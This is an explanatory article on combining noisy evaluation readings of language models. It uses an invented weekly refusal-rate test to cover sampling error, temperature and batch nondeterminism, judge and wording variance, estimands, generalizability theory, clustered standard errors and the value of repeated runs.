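# Combining noisy evaluation readings of an AI model across time and deployment settings

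## Why two readings of the same model differ

An evaluation of a language model is a test that measures one property of the model, such as how often it answers correctly, refuses harmful requests, or misbehaves when it works unsupervised. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments and outside testers run them to check developers' claims, and companies run them repeatedly on models already in use. The result is usually a single percentage, and repeating the test usually gives a slightly different one, even when nobody has knowingly changed anything.

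Other sciences have long had methods for combining many unreliable measurements into one reliable estimate, but AI evaluation adopted them late. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that evaluations are experiments and that evaluation researchers had largely ignored how other sciences plan and analyse experiments.

### From a question to a percentage

A reading is one score from one run of an evaluation, at one time and under one set of conditions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes how outside testers should produce a reading. The guide covers capability tests but not refusal tests, though the steps are the same for both.

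A test consists of items, each a single question or task. Software puts each item in a prompt, often with added instructions, and sends it to the model under chosen settings. A judge then scores the model's answer. For a multiple-choice item, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare the model's letter with the correct one. For free text, it is usually a second language model with a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. The software then averages the scores over all items. In a refusal test, an answer scores 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, so the average is the refusal rate.

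Readings can also differ because evaluators combine repeated runs in different ways. Suppose an evaluator runs one item five times, sending the same request each time, and the model refuses four times. The item scores 0.8 if the evaluator takes the mean, 1 if the majority decides, and 0 if a pass requires a refusal every time. The Network advises testers to record which rule they used, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings, and to keep the full logs of both the model and the judge.

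We use one invented example throughout. A company has deployed an assistant, and every Monday for 12 weeks it draws 200 harmful requests at random from a large pool and sends each one to the model once. The model refuses about 90% of them, but the weekly readings vary between about 86% and 94%. The company wants to know whether its assistant is getting worse, getting better or staying the same.

### Why one question gets several answers

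A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose that, for a borderline request, the opening of a refusal has a probability of 70% and the opening of a helpful answer 30%. The model then has about a 70% probability of refusing, and each run is one random draw, so ten runs will produce about seven refusals and three helpful answers.

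Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between tries. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draw) each time. A judge model sorted every answer into refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict in five tries. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a verdict. Unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects, with 89% of the requests for copyrighted text unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests into subjects by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense because the verdicts varied on subjects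 where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the clearest explanation. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores from one minute to the next, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the model picks. The changed token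 then affects everything the model writes after it.

The laboratory sent a large open model the same prompt, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once the engineers had rewritten the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Only people who run the model on their own machines can apply the fix, because those who use a provider's service can't control how their requests are batched.

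Near-ties between tokens also matter at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of chip and several batch sizes, and found negligible differences for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant differences between about 0.2 and 0.8. If a model refuses a request with near certainty, it will do so on any server.

Most of this variation does not affect the score. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero, and the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs for one small commercial model and 9% for an open one. But she compared only wording, and two differently worded refusals are scored the same. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also graded refusals. Only 12% to 58% of its answers repeated exactly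 between runs at temperature zero, but the verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled. At the same rate, between two and nine of the company's 200 verdicts would change if it immediately repeated a Monday's test. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the refusal rate would typically move by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

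Larsen's figures at temperature zero are higher, with 5% to 12% of requests getting more than one verdict. He allowed five tries per request and three possible verdicts, which gives a verdict more chances to change, and some of the changes came from the judge. For each of nine requests, one of his models gave five answers that were identical to the last character, and the judge still sorted them into different categories.

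Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this for its translation task on the ground that the remaining variation is confined to the few items where two options are almost equally likely. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature zero, because the setting changes the quantity being measured. Suppose the company's model always refuses 150 of the 200 requests and refuses each of the other 50 with a probability of 60%. At the temperature its users get, it refuses 180 on average, or 90%. At temperature zero, if a single token decides whether it refuses each request, it always takes the likelier option and refuses all 200, which gives a steady reading that is ten points too high. For a model in use, Miller's advice seems right. Temperature zero is also not always available, and *Validating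 Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

### How far chance alone moves a reading

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. When the refusal rate is 90%, nine scores in ten are 1, which is 0.1 from the mean, and one in ten is 0, which is 0.9 from the mean. The variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of scores that are 1.

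An average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates that arises from sampling alone:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.09/200) ≈ 0.021

Each Monday's reading has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the reading, so a reading of 90% has an interval of 85.8% to 94.2%. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so the company would need 800 requests to halve it.

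When two readings each have a standard error of 2.1 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. A drop from 92% to 89% between one Monday and the next is therefore ordinary. Over 12 Mondays with a constant true rate, the highest and lowest readings would differ by about 6.9 points on average. The company's readings differed by about 8 points, which chance alone is enough to explain, although a real fall of two points could also be present.

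The formula covers chance variation both in which requests the company drew and in which answers the model gave. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full, and the company's pool fits that description. If the company sent the same 200 requests every week, the choice of requests would no longer add to the differences between weeks. Suppose the model always refuses 170 of them, never refuses 10, and refuses each of the remaining 20 half the time. The weekly rate would still average 90%, but repeated readings would spread by only about 1.1 points. However, the readings would describe only those 200 requests, including whatever was unusual about them.

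### What else may have moved

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. An endpoint is the name through which a provider serves a model, and the system behind that name may change. Anthropic states that each model name from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards refers to one snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update, while some shorter names for earlier models point to the most recent dated version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests to the name gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A tester who uses a name that can be redirected may switch to a new model without changing any code. Using a fixed snapshot removes that risk, but server load can still vary.

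An occasion is the date and time when somebody takes a batch of readings, such as a particular Monday morning. A context is a deployment setting: chat, coding, or agent work, in which the model uses tools and acts on its own.

The company's readings could have wandered for any of these reasons:

- One week's 200 requests included more borderline cases than another's.
- Somebody reworded the requests or the instructions around them. In Nicholson's experiment, synonyms and other small changes at temperature zero raised the share of distinct answers from 24% to 57% for the commercial model, though again she compared text and not verdicts.
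- The company switched judges. Two judge models in Larsen's study graded the same 35,005 answers with the same rubric; one counted 87.0% as refusals and the other 80.4%. A gap of 6.6 points is three times the standard error of a Monday reading, and the model had no part in it.
- The model's random draws fell differently.
- The server changed. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guidance warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance because they store its numbers at lower precision or have misconfigured the software, and that average scores may not reveal it.
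- The provider put a new snapshot behind the endpoint.
- The users changed. If the company refreshes its pool from real requests, new users bring new kinds of request into the test. If it does not, the readings can hold steady while the refusal rate in actual use moves away from them.

The drift that would worry the company is a real change in the property over time, and only a change in the model or in how the provider serves it counts as that. The other causes either add noise or change what the test measures. A standard error of 2.1 points accounts only for the requests and the random draws. A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source, such as the judge or the day.

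The company must decide what to sample (which requests, wordings and contexts, and how many runs of each), when to sample it, and how to combine the results into one estimate. These decisions depend on each other. At 200 requests a week, the company sends 2,400 over 12 weeks. If it sent them all on one Monday, the formula would give a standard error of 0.6 points, but only for that Monday, and any server fault that morning would affect every answer. Spreading the requests over 12 Mondays covers the whole period, but each week's figure is rough, and a plain average of the twelve would hide a steady decline.

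## What a combined estimate is meant to estimate

The standard error of 0.6 points for 2,400 requests sent on one Monday is right for an estimate of that Monday's performance but much too small for an estimate of the year's. The data and arithmetic are the same in both cases, but the estimand, the quantity the evaluator wants to know, is different. Until the evaluator specifies the estimand, nobody can say whether to use a plain average, a weighted average or only the latest reading, or how wide the interval should be.

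### Five quantities behind one percentage

The company's 90% could be an estimate of at least five different things.

The narrowest quantity to estimate is the score on a fixed test, here the refusal rate on the 2,400 requests that the company sent over its 12 Mondays. If the model answers a tenth of them inconsistently, as before, the only randomness is in those answers. Usually, though, the company cares about requests it did not send. An estimate of the expected score on all requests of this kind, here the whole pool, also depends on which requests were drawn.

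Both of those describe the 12 test days together. An estimate for a single date has to come from that day's 200 requests, unless the company assumes that neighbouring weeks are similar. The effect of a server fault that morning is part of that date's value, because anyone using the assistant at the time also encountered the fault. For the long-run average over dates, the fault is chance variation that the interval has to allow for.

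Suppose the true rate varies from Monday to Monday with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company's readings, which span about 8 points, are consistent with this, since 12 readings would then span 9.5 points on average. The estimate of the long-run average then has a standard error of √((2.1² + 2²)/12), or 0.8 points. If the company had sent all 2,400 requests on one Monday, the standard error would be √(0.6² + 2²), or 2.1 points. Even readings from 12 Mondays give an average over Mondays only, with no information about weekends.

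The refusal rate in deployment depends on what users send. Suppose the model refuses 95% of blatant harmful requests and 70% of borderline ones. If four-fifths of the evaluation pool is blatant and the rest is borderline, the model refuses 90% of the pool. If half the harmful requests in real use are borderline, it refuses 82.5% of the harmful requests there. Testing more requests from the same pool would only narrow the interval around 90%.

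| Target quantity | What enters the interval | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 2,400 requests sent | The model's random draws | 0.3 |
| Expected score on the whole pool, over these 12 Mondays | Random draws, choice of requests | 0.6 |
| Value on one Monday | Random draws, choice of that day's 200 requests | 2.1 |
| Long-run average over Mondays | Random draws, choice of requests, choice of Mondays | 0.8 |
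| Rate that users will meet | All of these, plus uncertainty about the traffic mix | Unknown without data on real use |

Evaluators often compute one of these and use it in place of another. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a paper on comparing models using records of past use, makes this substitution explicitly. It aims to estimate each model's average value over the whole user population and its value in a given context, but on real benchmarks it scores one stored output per context and treats the result as an approximation.

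### Fixed and random factors

The table assumes one wording and one judge. A factor is anything that can differ between readings, such as the wording, the judge or the day. Evaluators treat a factor as fixed if the versions they tested are the only ones that matter to the target, and as random if those versions represent a larger set.

Suppose the company has four wordings of the assistant's standing instructions and splits each Monday's 200 requests evenly among them. After 12 weeks, each wording has had 600 requests, and the refusal rates are 86%, 89%, 91% and 94%, which average 90%. If the product uses only these four wordings, in equal shares, the differences between them add no uncertainty to the average, and the 95% interval is 90% ± 1.2 points.

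If customers will write their own instructions, the four wordings are a sample. Their rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.4/√4, or 1.7. Four values give only a rough estimate of how much wordings vary, so the multiplier rises from the usual 1.96 to 3.18 and the interval becomes 90% ± 5.4. Ten times as many requests would shrink the narrow interval to ± 0.4 but the wide one only to about ± 5.0, so the company would have to test more wordings to narrow it substantially.

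Wording is a fixed factor if someone repeating the study would use the same four wordings, and a random factor if they would write new ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and wordings as random but the judge and the temperature as fixed. People choose a judge on purpose and rarely want to generalise to a population of judges, and temperature is more like a dose that someone sets than a sample. Messing counts wordings as a sample only if they ask for the same thing, with the same rubric, content and answer format.

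An interval can also be too wide for its target. Messing's interval formula allows for judges and temperatures that the evaluator never tried. When the target was one fixed panel of judges, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time in simulations. A company using them for that target would take longer than necessary to notice a real fall.

Researchers differ on which choice to make. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing models across languages, will average over three models and seven non-English languages. It describes the result as a summary of only those models and languages, because they were not drawn at random. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three prompting strategies as a sample of common strategies in general. That claim is broader and harder to defend, since three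 strategies provide little information about how much strategies in general differ.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", an example of treating a random factor as fixed. Experimenters tested a particular set of words and drew conclusions about language in general, ignoring the chance that other words would have given different results.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) cite Clark in their re-analysis of the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. Its designers wrote 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. They found that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and treated the 100 underlying problems as the random sample, because 50 versions of one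 problem are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

A drop that misses significance can still be real, and 100 problems are too few to reveal a small drop. The 20 models were also fairly small, older ones. The re-analysis weakens the general claim but does not show that the variants were harmless. It also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, so the two sets of problems represented different populations. Adjusting for this difference removed the significance in about half of the remaining cases.

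### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which names two of these targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The report compares methods of estimating the two in simulations and on 22 commercial models tested on three common benchmarks.

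Evaluators usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the document, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. This is because the standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which matter if the questions could have been different but not if they are fixed. In the company's table, this is the gap between 0.6 and 0.3. The same answers can therefore show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

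In a NIST example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A single run of the table problems therefore gives a steadier estimate of benchmark accuracy. Repeated runs improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more on the logic task, where more of the noise comes from variation in answers to the same question.

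Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model. This regression estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it makes more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

The hardest assumption to check is that the questions resemble a random sample from some larger set. The company draws its questions from a real pool, so its generalized refusal rate has a clear meaning. For a benchmark whose questions were each chosen by hand, "similar questions" means the ones its writers would have produced with more time. NIST lets the evaluator choose which of the two measures to use and asks only that the choice be stated. Neither measure covers how the model behaves on other dates or in real use.

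### The prime numbers of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test had 500 questions asking whether a given number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. With 500 questions, chance cannot explain changes of that size.

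All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. When a model showed its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors without testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the test had measured which answer each version habitually gave, that this habit had flipped, and that the study contained no evidence of lost ability.

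Chen and colleagues revised the paper that August, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 scored 84% on the mixed set in March and 51% in June. If its results on the primes stayed as first reported, it got about 70% of the composites right in March and nearly all of them in June. From these figures, one can calculate its accuracy on a third target, all whole numbers in that range, about 11% of which are prime.

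| Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73% | 89% | 89% |

The same two snapshots show a collapse, a large fall or a clear improvement, depending on which questions are used. The last column supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the June version, which did about as well as a rule that ignores the number. It also shows that sampling questions in their natural proportions does not ensure that a score measures ability.

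Their judgement that all the versions were equally bad is less well supported. To rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, they had removed every composite with a factor below 30, which left only about 5% of the composites in the range. A March version that got 70% of ordinary composites right and almost none of those left after the filter was probably spotting small factors, a modest ability that the June version may have stopped using.

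The study's coding test has the same problem. Chen and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if the online judge accepted it exactly as written, and GPT-4's score on 50 problems fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%, although with only 50 problems that rise is less than two standard errors. The fall affected businesses that feed the output straight into other software, but not programmers who copy out the code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can be as disruptive for users as a loss of ability.

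### One headline number or several

People deciding whether to release or withdraw a model need a number to compare with a limit, and fixing that number's definition in advance prevents anyone from picking the most flattering average afterwards. A single number also takes less data to estimate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) studies evaluations in which somebody watches the results arrive and may stop at any time. An evaluator with one target mix of contexts can sample in that mix and treat all the answers as one stream. An evaluator who also wants a guaranteed interval for every context has to divide the data, and adding up the separate intervals gives a headline interval at least √J times as wide as the single-stream one for J equal contexts.

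With ordinary intervals and three equal contexts, the company's ± 1.2 points would become ± 2.1, or about ± 2.5 after adjusting for the chance that any of the three intervals is wrong. Hait presents this as a simplified case, and more precise methods exist for evaluators who need only the overall average.

A single number is a problem when readers don't learn what it estimates, and they seldom do. Confino's (2023) Fortune headline, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, reported a fall from 98% to 2%, which was accurate only for the prime-number task. An average can also stay level while performance gets worse in one context and improves in another.

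The best compromise seems to be to report one headline number per decision and to write down what it estimates before sending the first request. Results for each context can appear beside it with ordinary intervals and no guarantee of joint coverage. The company has two decisions, so it needs two numbers. To find out whether its assistant is getting worse, it needs the value on each Monday for a fixed pool. To tell customers how often the assistant refuses harmful requests, it needs the refusal rate that users encounter, which it cannot estimate from the Monday readings until it knows what its users send.

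## Splitting the noise by source: questions, wordings, judges and runs

The company's readings vary with the requests, the wording of the assistant's instructions, the judge and the model's random draws. A single standard error of 2.1 points does not separate these sources. A company with capacity for 2,000 more requests a week might use it to add new requests, try new wordings, bring in a second judge or repeat runs. Each option reduces only part of the noise, so the company has to know how large each part is.

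### A pilot to measure the noise, then a calculation to plan

Educational testers met this problem when they marked essays. A pupil's mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on how well the pupil writes. In the 1960s, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam helped to develop generalizability theory, which deals with how well a few observations represent all those the tester would have accepted. The universe score is the pupil's average over every acceptable topic and marker, and the theory predicts how far an actual mark is likely to fall from it.

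The work has two steps. The generalizability study is a pilot in which the tester collects scores under many combinations of topic and marker and estimates the variance component of each source. In the decision study, the tester uses these components to calculate the error of a planned exam with any number of topics and markers, without collecting new data.

Brennan (2025) works through an invented writing test in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992. Real differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Topic difficulty has a variance of 0.06, and rater strictness 0.02. The largest source of error, at 0.15, is the interaction between writers and topics, meaning that some people write well on one topic and badly on another. Raters' disagreements about particular people add 0.04, and the remaining variance is 0.12.

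To predict the error variance of an average, the tester divides each variance component by the number of topics, raters or both, depending on which it involves, and adds the results. With three topics and two raters, the error variance is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12, so the standard error is √0.12 ≈ 0.35. One topic marked by six raters also requires six gradings per person, but the standard error rises to 0.49 because the large topic components are no longer averaged over several topics.

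If the tester only wants to rank people who all wrote on the same topics for the same raters, a hard topic lowers everybody's mark equally, so the tester can ignore it. Brennan calls the remaining error the relative error, and in this example its standard error is 0.30. Someone who ranks models on one test needs the relative error, but the company wants to know the refusal rate itself, so it needs the full, absolute error.

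### The formula for a refusal rate

The company tests one model, so its formula is shorter than the one for essays. Suppose it sends N requests, each under V wordings of the assistant's instructions, with R runs of every combination, and always uses the same judge. The variance of the average score is

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(N·V) + σ²(run)/(N·V·R)

Suppose the components are as follows:

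- Items, 0.050. The model refuses blatant requests almost every time and borderline ones less often.
- Wordings, 0.001. The overall refusal rate differs between wordings with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.
- Items by wordings, 0.012. A wording may make the model stricter about requests for copyrighted text and more relaxed about medical ones.
- Runs, 0.027. The model does not always give the same answer to the same request.

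The components add up to 0.090, the variance of a single score at a refusal rate of 90%. The wording component is by far the smallest, but it matters most in the company's present design. The table shows each source's contribution to the variance of the average, in squared percentage points, and the resulting standard error.

| Design | Requests sent | Items | Wordings | Items × wordings | Runs | Standard error (points) |
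|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 200 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 3.8 |
| 200 items, 1 wording, 10 runs | 2,000 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 2,000 | 0.25 | 10.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 200 items, 5 wordings, 1 run | 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| 200 items shared out among 5 wordings | 200 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.5 |

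The usual formula has no wording term, so it gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the first design. All 200 scores share one wording, so they rise or fall together, and the spread among them doesn't reflect the wording's effect. Repeating the test on 12 Mondays doesn't help if the company keeps the same wording. The usual formula then gives 0.6 points for the combined average, but the actual standard error is 3.2.

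The usual formula would be right if the product only ever used this one wording, because the wording would then be a fixed factor. It would also be right if every request had its own wording, because the 200 scores would then be independent. The last row comes fairly close to that second case with the same 200 requests. The company writes five wordings and sends 40 requests under each, which cuts the standard error from 3.8 to 2.5 points.

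To estimate the components, the company could run a pilot with 50 requests, four wordings and three runs of each combination, for a total of 600 answers. It would first estimate the run component. The three answers to one request under one wording differ only by chance, so the run component is their variance averaged over all 200 combinations, which is 0.027.

The other components come from subtraction, because an average still contains some of the noise in what it averages. An average of three runs keeps a third of the run variance, or 0.009. If the 200 averages still vary by 0.021 after the company has removed the effect of each request and each wording, the interaction is 0.021 − 0.009 = 0.012. Each request's average over its 12 answers contains 0.012/4 of interaction and 0.027/12 of run noise, so if those averages have a variance of 0.055, about 0.050 comes from the requests themselves.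 The same kind of subtraction reduces the variance of the wording averages from 0.0014 to 0.001. When a component is small, subtraction can produce a negative number, and analysts then usually set the component to zero.

The pilot's weak point is again the small number of wordings. If wording effects follow a bell curve and a sample of four has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.8 to 12 points. Adding requests or runs would barely narrow this interval.

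Caching can also spoil the estimate of run noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of language models as judges, Anand (2026) sent every judging request three times through a service that stored earlier responses. In 99.8% of cases, the service returned the stored answer, so the repeats were byte-identical and the run noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because he had logged the identifier of every response.

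### Scores that come in groups

Language-model evaluators first encountered a simpler form of this correction in Miller (2024), which dealt with tests whose questions come in groups but did not estimate wording or judge components. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong, so the questions are not independent.

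His remedy, which economists and other social scientists already used, is the clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the distance of one score from the average by the distance of the other, and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs within groups

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When the questions are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

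Miller calculated both ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. On DROP, the ordinary error treats all 9,622 questions as independent, when they provide only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The method has since become easy to apply. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that calculates clustered confidence intervals by resampling whole groups, and stresses that all of its statistical routines are decades old.

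Repeated runs of one item also form a group, as do all the answers under one wording. However, the clustered formula needs many groups. With a single wording there is only one group, and the wording's effect can't be seen in the data, so the company has to try several wordings.

### What repeated runs can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the run component on programming problems. They gave 99 recent problems from the programming practice site LeetCode to 16 models, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination. LeetCode's judge marked all 15,840 programs as accepted or not, so there was almost no judging noise.

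For one wording, the variance of the average over N questions with R runs each is (σ²(item) + σ²(run)/R)/N. More runs shrink only the run term, so repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + σ²(run)/σ²(item) compared with a single run. Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. They also report the correlation between two runs of the same problem, which equals σ²(item)/(σ²(item) + σ²(run)). It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models they summarise, with a median of 0.74, so a second run mostly repeated the first. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

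The ceiling had a median of 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%. The best case was 23%. These gains are far smaller than in an illustration by Miller, which assumed that the probability of a correct answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Under that assumption, two runs would cut the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds. The gains were smaller in the study because repetition helps with items that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and few of the programming problems were of this kind. The study also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the result holds at the higher temperatures common in other coding evaluations.

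Treating repeated runs as separate questions does more harm than running each question once. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs, and a 95% interval that treats those runs as independent is 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is 18.2 points wide for performance on new problems of this kind and 4.1 points wide for performance on these 99 problems. Assuming independence therefore makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide for these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking could not be distinguished.

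The company's invented figures fall within the measured range. Under one wording, the variance is 0.050 + 0.012 = 0.062 between requests and 0.027 between runs, which gives a correlation of 0.70 and a ceiling of 1.44. If the company cares only about this wording, repeating every request without limit would narrow its interval by at most 17%.

Repeats can still be worth paying for when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per item as √(σ²(run)·c_item/(σ²(item)·c_run)), where c_item is the cost of one new item and c_run the cost of one run. If a new harmful request cost the company ten times as much as a run, because somebody had to write and check it, the best number would be about two. If requests came free from its pool, the company should send each one once. Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs in a pilot, because one run per item isn't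 enough to separate the variance components.

### Why comparisons favour repetition

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to contradict the programming study. It found that the noise from runs ("prediction noise") is usually larger than the noise from questions ("data noise"), and that averaging over runs helps a great deal.

The studies agree once it is clear what each one estimates. Zhou and colleagues looked at the interval around one model's score. Wang looked at the difference between two models on the same questions. When a question is hard for both models, its difficulty lowers both scores and disappears from the difference. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question before calculating the variance, and so takes advantage of this:

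Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov, is large when the same questions are hard for both models, as is often the case with current models. Pairing does not cancel run noise, because the two models' random draws are unrelated, and run noise is often most of the noise that remains.

Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. If the evaluator runs each model once and treats the two scores as unrelated, the gap has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the data noise in a paired comparison was typically less than half the prediction noise.

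The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller had earlier predicted this shift for a true-or-false test. At temperature 1, with question difficulty spread evenly, a third of the variance lies between questions and two-thirds between runs. At temperature zero, the model's answer to each question is always right or always wrong, so the run noise vanishes but the variance between questions triples. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores therefore replaces noise that repeated runs could average out with noise that they can't.

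If the company draws new requests each week, the difference in refusal rate between two Mondays has a standard error of about 3.0 points. If it sends the same 200 requests under the same wording, the item and wording terms cancel and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Running each request five times on both days would bring it to 0.7. This assumes that the model's treatment of individual requests has not changed. Repeated runs could more than halve the noise in the weekly comparison, though they would do little to make the company's public refusal rate more precise.

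Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the finding may not hold for refusals. His method also needs a correction for run noise, which is easy to forget. With five answers per question, the variance of the question averages still includes a fifth of the run variance. In his check on the MATH500 data, estimates that ignored this were off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

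### When the judge is the largest source

The judge adds the same kinds of terms as the wording. With M judges, these are σ²(judge)/M for general strictness, σ²(item × judge)/(N·M) for disagreements about particular answers, and σ²(wording × judge)/(V·M) for judges that react differently to the same instructions. If the company uses one judge, the strictness term stays at σ²(judge) however many requests it sends.

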